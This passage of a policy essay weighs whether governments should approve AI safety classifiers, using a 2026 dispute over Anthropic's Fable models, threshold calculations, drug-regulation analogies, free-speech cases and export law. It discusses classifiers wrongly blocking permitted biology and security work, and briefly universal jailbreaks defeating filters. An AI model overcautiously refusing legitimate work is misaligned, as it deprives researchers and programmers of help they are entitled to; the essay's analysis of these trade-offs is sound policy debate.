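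Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for the critics because he spoke publicly and for the bureau that issued the order. A congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order. By describing the consequences of not volunteering, he made the programme less voluntary.

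The official description is still partly right. The framework leaves out open models and probably many less advanced ones, so most developers can release models without asking permission. The threat may also be weaker than it looks, since a court might not uphold another order like the one in June. If a developer skipped the review and the Commerce Department did nothing, much of the critics' claim would be wrong.

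For the few companies that make the most capable closed models, however, "de facto licensing" describes the summer's events more accurately, though it may suggest more order than there was. Licensing systems usually have published conditions, written reasons for denying a license and some way to appeal. Without these, a developer doesn't know how strict its classifiers have to be. Because a blocked launch would hurt it far more than some extra refusals by its model, it has a reason to make the classifiers stricter than officials would have required.

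## The argument for government approval, premise by premise

Proposals to license AI models predate Fable 5. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* quotes Markus Anderljung and colleagues, who had proposed "a governmental license to widely deploy a frontier AI model", like those for aircraft and banks. In the spring of 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, suggested approving models roughly as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a similar system modelled on aviation. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes independent testing of the most capable models and a government power to block those that fail.

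The case for approving a classifier before release has five premises:

- Misuse mostly harms people other than the developer and its customers, so developers protect against it too little.
- Competition pushes developers to loosen their classifiers, so only a rule that binds all of them will hold.
- Governments know of threats that companies can't see.
- A public agency can judge a classifier, and it will count wrongful blocks as well as missed attacks.
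- Approval reaches enough of the dangerous capability to matter.

Some of these are good reasons for government testing or a minimum standard, but weak reasons for making an official approve each classifier.

### Misuse mostly harms outsiders

When an extortionist uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, and most of them have no dealings with the developer. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal rules, argues that companies decide for themselves how much protection is enough and too often put profit before public safety. Under the proposal, the government would define the hazards and independent examiners would check the safeguards. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI makes the same point in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, comparing regulators to referees and saying that "regulation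 should never come from industry".

A simple calculation shows when this argument works. Suppose a missed harmful request causes an expected loss of $10,000 and a wrongful block costs $1. By the threshold rule, the developer should block requests with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. But suppose the developer bears only 5% of the loss from a missed harmful request, through lawsuits and lost customers, and half the cost of a wrongful block. It would then serve its own interests best with a threshold of about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times too high.

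If the developer bore 5% of the harm from misuse and 5% of the harm from wrongful blocks, self-interest would lead it to the right threshold. So the premise holds only if developers bear a smaller share of the harm from misuse than of the harm from wrongful blocks, and showing that misuse harms outsiders doesn't establish that. The condition is probably met, since a blocked customer can cancel a subscription, while a hospital may never learn which model its attacker used. But wrongful blocks hurt outsiders too. If a classifier stops a chemist from finding a drug, the patients who would have taken it lose far more than the developer does.

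The usual objection is that reputation and liability already make developers careful. Fable 5 is good evidence for this. No American law required Anthropic to block almost all biology or adopt its widest safety margin so far, but it did both even though this annoyed its customers.

One careful developer doesn't show that the others will be careful, though. Anthropic had spent two months telling the public that models of this class were dangerous, so a disaster would have embarrassed it more than most companies. In protein-design tests by Weidener and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro usually helped with dual-use requests, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's models often refused even harmless ones. These companies faced much the same laws but set their safeguards very differently, and an attacker can choose among their models.

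Liability also works badly for the largest losses, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. If its model contributed to a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, it would go bankrupt after paying a small part of the damage. Insurers would have the same difficulty. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* adds that legal protections written for makers of military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail.

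Existing legislation mostly lets developers choose the level of protection. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with rules abroad, finds that the most demanding bills failed and that those that became law match what the industry already does.

There is therefore a fairly strong case that someone other than the developer should influence how much misuse a classifier lets through. Heavier liability or a minimum standard could achieve that without anyone approving individual products. Policymakers could also combine these approaches. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI* that drug approval has long existed alongside lawsuits and professional self-regulation.

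### Competition pushes developers to loosen

A developer that loosens its classifier can win customers immediately, while everyone shares the extra risk. A strict developer may achieve little if attackers can use a rival's model. Adam Gleave, who heads the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". In June, Anthropic asked for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers".

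Loosening a classifier under pressure looks much like improving it, because both reduce the number of blocks. An outsider could tell them apart by running the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests and comparing the written rules. If wrongful blocks fall and misses don't rise, the classifier has improved. If misses rise under the same rules, the developer has accepted more risk. If the rules have changed, the developer has decided to allow something it used to forbid.

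Developers publish only part of the information needed for this comparison, but the changes of 2026 give some indication:

| Change | Effect | Evidence of loosening to keep up with rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic ended Fable 5's hidden limits | Users could see the limits, which stayed in place | No |
| OpenAI strengthened GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards | They blocked about ten times more activity | No, this was tightening |
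| Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier | About 85% fewer fallbacks, with dual-use research still blocked | Little, though the miss rate is unpublished |
| OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less | More help with dual-use security work | Weak, because only vetted users get it |
| Anthropic let Fable 5.1 users search source code for flaws | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions, together with better accuracy | Some |

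The two OpenAI cases are the hardest to reconcile with a simple race to loosen classifiers. In *GPT-5.6*, its safety report for the model, OpenAI says it was deliberately starting conservatively and admits that this causes friction for harmless users. The tenfold figure covers "potentially harmful activity", so it doesn't show how many of the extra blocks were correct. But OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for the same programmers and still chose to block more. It also delayed another model, Astra, because of its hacking ability, and released GPT-5.6-Cyber three days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*. OpenAI would not have delayed Astra if it cared only about speed.

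Fable 5.1 fits the premise better. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents the new safeguards as a response to customers' feedback. Anthropic could also justify the change by its policy on cyber help that other models already give. But that policy also lets competition loosen safeguards, because each company can cite a rival's latest model as a reason to allow more. Each step may be harmless by itself, since the help is already available elsewhere. The harm comes from the first company to offer a new dangerous ability, so a common rule has to restrain that company before the others follow.

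None of these cases clearly shows a developer accepting more missed attacks to keep up with a rival. But the record is short and outsiders can't see the thresholds, so such a case could have gone unnoticed.

Competition also seems to affect when companies release models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now heads a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says in the same Axios article that companies have "extremely strong commercial incentives to launch fast". Fable 5's early launch harmed biologists, not potential victims of an attack. A rule meant to counter competitive pressure should therefore limit both wrongful blocks and misses.

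A developer's motives for wanting a common rule also deserve some suspicion. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to "lock in its own dominance". A company that already pays for expensive safeguards gains if its rivals have to pay too. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would exempt small companies by covering only developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. This answers the complaint about start-ups, but the rules would still bind Anthropic's main competitors.

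The framework also offers a modest remedy for competitive loosening. It would require developers to publish a new safety report whenever they release a model with "materially weaker safeguards" than an earlier model of similar or greater ability, so rivals, customers and officials would learn of the change. A minimum standard would go further and forbid developers to weaken safeguards beyond a certain point.

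Case-by-case approval is less suited to this problem because it may not produce a common rule. In June the government forced Fable off the market over coding help that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could also give, but those models stayed on sale.

### Governments know of threats that companies cannot see

An intelligence agency might know that a particular group is trying to grow a particular bacterium, or which flaws foreign hackers have found in a country's power grid. Such facts should affect what a classifier blocks, because they change both the chance that a request is harmful and the damage it could do. A developer that knew about the group could block more questions about that bacterium without restricting the rest of microbiology further.

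*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* relies on this kind of knowledge. It proposes that defence, intelligence and health agencies work with national laboratories and the government's standards institute to sort AI hazards into levels, each with its own required safeguards. The June executive order called for a classified test of cyber ability, which also assumes that officials have knowledge to contribute.

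But officials can share knowledge without approving products. Some of it is already public, like the intelligence assessment that Anthropic cited to explain Fable's biology filter. Officials could share more sensitive facts with a few of the developer's employees who have security clearances. They can also keep the facts to themselves, test the classifier with secret questions, and tell the developer only which general areas need work. According to CSIS, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed before the June order to let CAISI test their models for national security risks.

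Sharing information with developers has limits. A list of worrying pathogens can leak, and a developer can't easily fix a classifier if told only that it "failed". Officials might also be unable to reveal their evidence to a developer that won't act without seeing it. A veto would settle that case in the government's favour. Nobody knows how often such cases arise, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the secret evidence was sound.

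In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic could show that weaker models matched the results in Amazon's report only because it was eventually able to examine the report. If the report had been classified, an official could have made the same decision and Anthropic might never have been able to check the evidence for it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies a related weakness in the executive order. The director of the NSA helps set the secret standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The paper proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. This would be a sensible improvement to secret testing, whether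 or not the government also had a veto.

Companies also know about threats that governments can't see. After Anthropic previewed Mythos in April, the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives. CSIS concludes that developers were driving both the technology and the policy debate. In June a company again alerted the government. Developers see the requests people send, while agencies see other evidence about attackers, so both would estimate risk better if they exchanged information. Requiring them to do so would achieve this more directly than giving governments the power to approve classifiers.

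### An agency can judge a classifier and will count both errors

This premise combines a claim about competence with a claim about motives, and approval needs both.

Government testers found serious weaknesses when they attacked Anthropic's classifiers, so officials are clearly competent to do part of the job. Doing it for every important release would require many more people. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022 and that nothing similar exists for AI. Toner told Axios that the country needs "a technically capable government agency" that can engage closely with companies. Amodei, who supports a government veto, concedes that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well.

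*Certified Safe* (2024) urges governments to consider approval seriously, but says they should pursue several other measures before applying it to frontier models. Someone can therefore support approval in principle and still think today's agencies aren't ready.

The worry about officials' motives is that they get blamed for disasters but not for work that never happens. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* calls the people who die waiting for a delayed medicine an "invisible graveyard". An official who approves a classifier that later lets through a devastating attack may have to explain it to Congress, but if the classifier stops a biologist from developing a vaccine, nobody will know there could have been one.

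This bias would push the threshold in the opposite direction from the developer's. In the same example, a missed request causes a $10,000 loss and a wrongful block causes a $1 loss. An official who feels the full loss from a miss but only a tenth of the loss from a wrongful block will prefer a threshold of about 1 in 100,000. The right threshold was 1 in 10,000, and the self-interested developer's was 1 in 1,000. On these invented numbers, the developer and the official are each wrong by a factor of ten, so moving the decision from the developer to the official would replace missed attacks with wrongful blocks.

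#### What drug approval shows

Medicine has the longest record of this problem. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it. By the article's account, the agency took until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and angina, and experts estimate that this and related delays killed thousands of people a year. The article is advocacy against AI licensing and doesn't include the experts' method, so the estimate deserves caution. But the example shows how a delay can kill people without causing an obvious scandal.

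Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated the benefits and harms of laws that let the agency charge drug companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. They estimated that faster access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the agency approved and later withdrew for safety reasons took at most about 56,000. This suggests that reviews had been too slow, and that Congress could correct much of the problem with money and deadlines, without abolishing approval.

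Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, applied a version of the threshold rule to drug trials. The conventional standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. They calculated that the best figure would be roughly 25% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments, and a little over 1% for prostate cancer. The usual standard was far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer because the harms from a wrong decision differ so much between the two diseases. One national error rate for classifiers in both biology and cybersecurity would have the same defect.

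Deadlines also carry a safety risk. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA had approved just before a deadline, although FDA staff disputed the data. Toner expects a similar problem in AI, where time pressure could easily lead companies to rush anything they have to do before a release. She would rather have officials assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every three months, whether or not a release is coming.

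#### How classifiers differ from drugs

AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* objects that "AI models are not drugs". That is true, but the differences don't all count against approval. Carpenter and Ezell set out what drug approval depends on, and most of their conditions can be applied to classifiers as well as to whole models:

| | Drugs | Safety classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency approves | A molecule that stays the same | Software that a developer may retrain every month |
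| What can go wrong | Mostly known harms, such as liver damage | Attacks by people who study the filter and adapt |
| What the tests show | How often a harm occurs among patients | How the filter handles requests that testers thought of |
| Who suffers from a bad approval | Mainly patients who took the drug | Mainly people who never used the model |
| How easily people can avoid the system | Doctors, insurers and pharmacies make it hard | Anyone can download an open model |

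The second row is the most serious problem for an approving agency. Clinical trial results remain a fair guide after a drug is approved because nobody is trying to make the drug fail. A classifier's miss rate goes out of date because attackers start looking for a new method as soon as the old one stops working. Carpenter and Ezell add that testers tend to study scenarios that people have already imagined. For example, regulators' stress tests of banks before the 2008 crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

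The difference in who is harmed supports regulation. A patient can accept a drug's risks in the hope of a cure, but a bank's customers never agreed to someone else's use of a hacking tool.

Wrongful blocks are also easier to count than deaths from a delayed drug, since an agency can test a classifier on ordinary questions. Those tests would still miss the projects that people never start because they expect a refusal, and whatever everyone loses while a model waits for approval.

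It is unclear whether officials would use this information. No public evidence shows that they asked about wrongful blocks before they cleared Fable 5. China's standard does include a limit on refusals, so a government can count both errors if its rules require it. Anthropic's proposal omits excessive blocking from the four violations that would allow an agency to act, which include missing reports and an evaluation that finds a significant risk of catastrophe.

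Blocked users could also put pressure on the agency. More than 1,000 people protested outside the FDA in 1988 to demand access to experimental AIDS treatments. The security executives' letter in June showed that security professionals can organise too. A few hundred toxicologists or a class of virology students would find it harder to get attention.

Amodei seems divided about this kind of agency. He wants government to block unsafe models, but he fears that drug regulators will hold up medicines that AI helps to discover, in a system where a typical candidate already takes seven or eight years. He says the two cases differ because AI's risks are new and fast, while the problem in medicine is rules designed for slower progress. That may justify more caution about AI, but officials at an AI agency would still have the same incentive to avoid blame as those at the FDA, and probably less experience.

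#### Favouritism

An agency could also judge classifiers by the wrong criteria. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that an AI version of the FDA would probably punish companies that the government dislikes. Some officials expressed hostility towards Anthropic in June, which makes this easy to imagine. CSIS notes that the executive order gives the White House chief of staff a role in designating covered models, which suggests that political judgement may count for more than technical skill.

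Anthropic's framework suggests limiting the agency to acting on the four listed violations, requiring it to treat equally capable models alike, and possibly making it ask a court for any penalty. These limits would make favouritism harder, but they would also move the system away from approval, because an agency that has to prove a violation in court no longer decides for itself whether a classifier is good enough.

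#### Slow updates

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says that drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, while many AI models last only 10 to 15 months. Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 after just 12 weeks. A 30-day review would take up more than a third of that time. Castro (2026) accepts in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that the cybersecurity concerns are legitimate but still considers approval the wrong response.

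Delay can also make people less safe. Suppose the service in the earlier example normally misses one of the 100 harmful requests it receives each day, and then someone publishes a universal jailbreak that lets all 100 through. If the developer has to wait 30 days for approval to fix the classifier, the service will answer about 3,000 more harmful requests. An approval system would have to let developers tighten a classifier first and report the change afterwards.

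Drug regulation gives little reason for confidence in approving products early and requiring more tests later, which some people propose as a solution. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. It found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. Companies might likewise fail to keep promises to fix a classifier's wrongful blocks after launch, unless approval expired automatically.

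#### A classifier that fails everywhere

Approval might also make classifiers more alike. Once an agency has accepted one design, the quickest way for other developers to get approval is to copy it. One universal jailbreak could then work against all their classifiers, as it could if the state supplied a single classifier to everyone.

Variety isn't always safer, though. Suppose five developers use different classifiers, and each classifier has an independent 10% chance of suffering a universal jailbreak in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is about 41%, and an attacker needs only one failure. If all five developers used the same classifier and its chance of failure were still 10%, attackers would succeed less often.

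But that chance would probably rise, because attackers who had divided their effort among five targets could now concentrate on one. If the attacks on the shared classifier were like five independent attempts, its chance of failure would also be 41%, and a failure would affect all five developers at once. A shared classifier is therefore better only if the developers' combined work on defence outweighs the attackers' combined effort. Otherwise it offers no more protection, and it leaves users without an alternative when the government orders a shutdown.

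A standard that specifies error rates and leaves the design open avoids most of this. Approval could too if the agency judged only test results, but officials who fear blame may still prefer familiar designs.

### Approval reaches enough of the danger

If an attacker can download an equally capable model, the approved model's classifier won't prevent the attack. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the August framework leaves out American open models, and American officials have little control over Chinese ones. Strict filters might also send legitimate users to models with no separate classifier.

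A government can at least find the largest developers in its own country. Carpenter and Ezell note that training a frontier model takes enormous computing power in large data centres, so the companies that supply the computing could notice an undeclared project. Detection becomes harder if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power or to add dangerous abilities to existing models.

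Supporters reply that the strongest closed models are months ahead of open ones, and that keeping a dangerous ability from attackers for those months has some value. That value depends on what defenders do in the meantime. In the earlier model of software patching, defenders fixed a flaw in time in 82% of cases when only they had the new tool, and in 18% when attackers had it too. A six-month delay would help greatly if hospitals and power companies used the tool and installed the patches, but much less if they were also blocked from using it.

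Defences against biological attacks take longer to prepare. Anthropic's framework notes that medical stockpiles and outbreak detection systems take years to build. It recommends these defences against attacks "wherever the capability originates", which implies that rules for developers won't reach every dangerous model. Six months would still be useful if governments started building immediately, and it would spare the public six months of exposure to the risk.

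The lead also varies by task. By June, open models had caught up on the kind of code review in Amazon's report, but apparently not on fully autonomous attacks. An approval system could do some good against autonomous attacks, but blocking ordinary code review would mostly burden programmers.

The restrictions should therefore end when open models catch up. If an open model can design a certain exploit as well as Fable can, a classifier that still blocks Fable from doing so serves little purpose. An agency would have to test open models regularly to know when they had caught up, even if it had no power over them. It would also have to withdraw old restrictions, which officials who fear blame might be slow to do.

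### Which premises require approval

The arguments about outside harm and competition support a minimum standard that binds all leading developers. The standard could limit how many harmful requests a classifier misses and how many legitimate ones it blocks, with penalties for companies that fail to meet it. Neither argument justifies having officials choose between two classifiers that both meet the standard.

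Officials' secret knowledge is a reason for government testing and for closer exchanges of information with developers. It is a reason for a veto only when officials know something they can't share, can't turn into a test and can't persuade the developer to act on.

Approving a particular classifier depends much more on the agency than setting minimum standards does. Officials would have to judge the classifier better than a fixed test could, fairly weigh the harm of blocking legitimate requests against the harm of allowing dangerous ones, and decide quickly. There is promising but limited evidence that they could do the first, and weak evidence that they could do the other two. Approval also helps only if the classifier controls access to the dangerous capability, which it does for some tasks until open models catch up. Minimum standards have the same limitation, but they waste less effort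 when an open model catches up because they don't require a new review of every release.

Carpenter and Ezell give the best reason to go beyond standards and testing. They argue that tests and a veto strengthen each other, because a regulator can insist on proper tests when a company can't launch without them. Drug companies also behave well towards the FDA because they will need its approval for their next product. Britain's AI Security Institute has no veto, and Anthropic could launch Mythos 5.1 without giving it early access.

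The main proposals differ on whether a model's release could be blocked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's plan, under which an evaluator could not stop a release, with Anthropic's, under which the government could block or reverse one. On Lawfare, former White House adviser Dean Ball and his co-author Frazier discussed a lighter, voluntary framework in which CAISI would "kick the tires" of new models.

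However, a government could have a veto over launches without controlling the classifier's settings. It could forbid a launch until the company had completed independent tests and met published limits on both errors. Officials could then stop a release, but they couldn't demand a stricter threshold from a company that had already met the limits. Whoever set those limits would still need to know how much harm a missed request does.

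## Free speech and legal authority

A US official who wants a say in what a model refuses needs authority from Congress and must respect the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. The Commerce Department's legal authority in June was doubtful, and the Supreme Court has ruled against officials who coerce companies into suppressing speech. But a privately negotiated classifier is hard to challenge, because courts haven't decided whether a model's answers are speech and outsiders rarely know what officials asked for.

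### Pressure on a middleman

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. If Anthropic chooses on its own to block questions about viruses, its users have no constitutional claim. They might have one if officials forced Anthropic to block those questions.

Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which stops expression before it occurs instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would endanger national security. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* quotes a description of the June export controls as "a prior restraint on expression justified by speculative risk".

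Officials can also restrain speech indirectly, by pressuring those who distribute it. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The notices thanked distributors for their cooperation and reminded them that the commission could recommend prosecutions. A police officer would then visit one distributor to ask what he had done about the list, and the distributor withdrew the books. The commission could not ban books, but the Court held that it was running an unconstitutional system of prior restraint, because people rarely ignore officials who hint at prosecution.

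*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that she told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would be lenient about other violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation, because officials may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it to punish or suppress someone's speech.

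*Murthy v. Missouri*, which the Court decided four weeks later, shows how such a case can fail. Two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court held that the plaintiffs had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case, because they couldn't trace the removal of their posts to the officials. The platforms had removed similar posts before the officials got involved and often still used their own judgement afterwards. The plaintiffs also wanted an order against future pressure, so they had to show that such pressure was likely to harm them again. Because it found no standing, the Court didn't decide whether the officials had coerced anyone.

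The pressure on Anthropic in June was much stronger than a hint, because the government had taken the company's best product off the market and let it return with a stricter classifier. Anthropic trained that classifier during the shutdown to block a technique the company considered harmless, so a user could trace it to the government more easily than the *Murthy* plaintiffs could trace the removal of their posts. But Fable blocked many cybersecurity requests before the government got involved, so the user would have to show that a particular request would have got through in early June. Anthropic also loosened the classifier in September, so a judge might ask what an order against the officials would still change.

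A company under government pressure is usually best placed to sue, but it usually complies instead. In *Bantam Books*, the publishers sued rather than the distributor, and in *NRA v. Vullo*, the NRA sued rather than Lloyd's.

Anthropic went to court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk and won on 27 August. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that officials had retaliated against the company for publicly criticising their views on military AI. The court cited *Vullo* in rejecting the government's argument that a contract dispute involved no speech.

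That ruling protects what Anthropic says about limits on its models, but doesn't clearly protect the limits themselves. *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), from EFF, a digital-rights group that supported the company in court, notes that the judge left open whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are protected speech. A retaliation claim over the June order would also have been harder to win, because officials could cite Amazon's report. In the Pentagon case, the government offered only a four-page memo as its rationale and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

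### SpeechMap's argument

SpeechMap, a project that measures which requests AI models refuse, made the fullest free-speech case against the Fable settlement in July 2026. It accepts that nobody was trying to suppress speech.

SpeechMap first argues that the shutdown reduced Anthropic's freedom to change its own filters. Before then, the filters were voluntary, and the company could have loosened any of them as a business decision. Afterwards, it could not safely do so, because it knew what might happen if officials thought a filter too weak. SpeechMap concludes that Anthropic "cannot meaningfully remove or loosen" at least the cybersecurity filters.

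That prediction was too strong. Anthropic loosened the biology filter in August and the cybersecurity filter in September, and the export controls did not return. Officials may have agreed to the changes privately, or Anthropic may have wanted to loosen the filters further but not dared to. The settlement evidently didn't stop Anthropic from loosening the filters, but it could still be keeping them tighter than the company would choose.

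SpeechMap next argues that outsiders can't tell the company's choices from the state's. It gives three possible histories for the biology filter: officials made no demands about biology, they were ready to make demands but found the filter strict enough already, or they made demands that the filter already met. All three would look the same from outside, and SpeechMap says a request for government records couldn't show which one happened because a company that complies in advance leaves no written record of it.

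This is right when a company complies before officials demand anything. If officials did make demands, though, the people who were present know about them, and a court could order them to testify. But plaintiffs need some evidence before a lawsuit gets that far, and *Murthy* shows how much evidence a court may require.

The legal scholar Jack Balkin uses the term "digital prior restraint" for government pressure on platforms to block what people have written. SpeechMap points out that a model's filter acts earlier, so the text may never get written. It treats a model's help with writing as more like a printing press than a finished page, and compares the filter to the old licensing of presses, which left everyone free to talk in the town square but controlled the means of producing speech at scale.

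#### Users can still write for themselves

SpeechMap accepts this, but says a refusal works like a tax on certain subjects. It expects the effect to grow as people do more of their writing with AI.

For now, safety classifiers hinder most writing very little. Licensing laws were meant to cover every press, whereas someone whose question Fable blocks usually gets an answer from Opus and can also try another company's model, so an essay on vaccines will still get written. The comparison with press licensing would be much stronger if officials negotiated similar limits with every leading developer. It already has some force for people who need the strongest model, such as a researcher explaining a newly discovered flaw in a large program.

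#### Operational help is conduct

Ransomware requested for an attack on a hospital is a tool for a crime, and the law has long punished people who help criminals with words. SpeechMap objects to the same filters blocking essays and explanations.

Courts have had trouble separating speech from conduct. Midpage's *Defense Distributed v. United States* summarizes a case about posting gun designs online. The government argued that it was regulating the conduct of exporting, and the company argued that its files were speech. The appeals court refused to suspend the rules while the case continued, but did not decide who was right. The Cato Institute told the court that speech doesn't lose protection just because someone could use it unlawfully.

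*Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, a 1981 Justice Department opinion, concluded that requiring a licence for technical data was presumptively unconstitutional if the government had no more than a reasonable basis for believing that foreigners might take the data abroad and use it to make arms.

The argument from conduct is therefore a strong defense of blocking ransomware but a weak defense of the safety margin, which by definition consists of requests that are probably harmless. The classifier that Anthropic added in July blocked more of these requests.

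#### The review concerned cyber capability

SpeechMap argues that this makes matters worse because the legal doctrines apply to pressure aimed at expression, and so none of them covers a restriction that limits speech by accident.

Courts can strike down a licensing scheme that covers speech and gives officials too much discretion, even if its purpose is security. Purpose still matters, because judges are more lenient towards a rule aimed at what software does than towards one aimed at what people say. A filter that blocks working exploits would therefore be easier to defend than one that blocks discussion of them.

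#### What SpeechMap measured

SpeechMap ran its test prompts on the redeployed Fable and found "movement in a small fraction of prompts", but gave no figures. It argues that the small fraction shouldn't reassure anyone, because the important change was in who controls the boundary.

A test of refusals can't show who controls them, but the result suggests that the settlement suppressed very little speech. The test may be less informative about the effect on programmers, because SpeechMap studies what models will help people say, while the July classifier was aimed at work on code.

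### Are a model's answers speech?

No US court has settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The best-known ruling came in May 2025, in a case against Character Technologies over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used its chatbot. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* explains that the judge let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's output, but declined at that stage to hold that the output was protected speech. The case was settled in January 2026, before any appeals court could consider it.

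Later cases have not filled the gap. A Georgia court treated a false statement by ChatGPT much like any other alleged libel and ruled for OpenAI. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that on 4 September 2026 a federal court in Minnesota refused to suspend a state ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. The court relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, and xAI has appealed. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes another dispute over the free-speech defence, in a lawsuit about a mass shooting at Florida State University.

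Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, gives two reasons for protecting model outputs: people have a right to receive information whatever its source, and developers make expressive choices when they train a model and design its guardrails.

The right to receive information gives a user blocked by a classifier the stronger argument, because it doesn't require the machine to have rights. Christian Dobson Santiago, in *The Listener's First Amendment*, relies on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to make a special request for "communist political propaganda" sent from abroad. The Americans who wanted to read it had rights to assert even if the foreign governments that sent it had none.

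Opponents say that a model's output isn't speech because the model strings words together without meaning anything by them. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* makes this argument, citing a well-known 2021 paper that called language models parrots. The argument is a reasonable objection to giving the model rights but a weak one to protecting the reader's rights, because a virology student can learn from a correct explanation whether or not the system that produced it meant anything.

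Barthold's other reason is that guardrails are the developer's editorial choice. If that choice is protected, the government would need a strong justification to make Anthropic block more, and it might also need one to set a legal limit on wrongful blocks. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether decisions that companies leave to AI express any human judgement. A classifier is a mixed case because people write its rules and choose its threshold, but its individual decisions, such as flagging a question about giraffes as dangerous, are automated.

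Even if courts protect outputs, governments could still regulate them. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, judges a rule by its purpose and by how enforcing it would affect speech. Dobson Santiago would protect the ideas a system communicates and leave its functional design open to regulation, though he admits that a chatbot's design and its output are often the same thing. A law requiring a working safety filter seems to regulate design, but once officials specify which answers the filter must stop, the law becomes hard to distinguish from a rule about content.

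### What export-control law covers

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal basis for the June order "facially plausible", and separated three things the government might be trying to control:

| What the government controls | Does export law cover it? | Whom the control reaches |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Most clearly | Anthropic's foreign employees, since ordinary users never receive them |
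| Particular dangerous answers | Arguably, if they contain information necessary to develop or use controlled items | Foreign users who would get those answers |
| Any remote use of the model | Doubtful | Every foreign user |

The order covered all three groups. Rozenshtein wrote before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, and the letter made the government's case look weaker. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Commerce also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, which seems a better fit. The letter named the models themselves, so a theory based on particular answers doesn't match what Commerce did.

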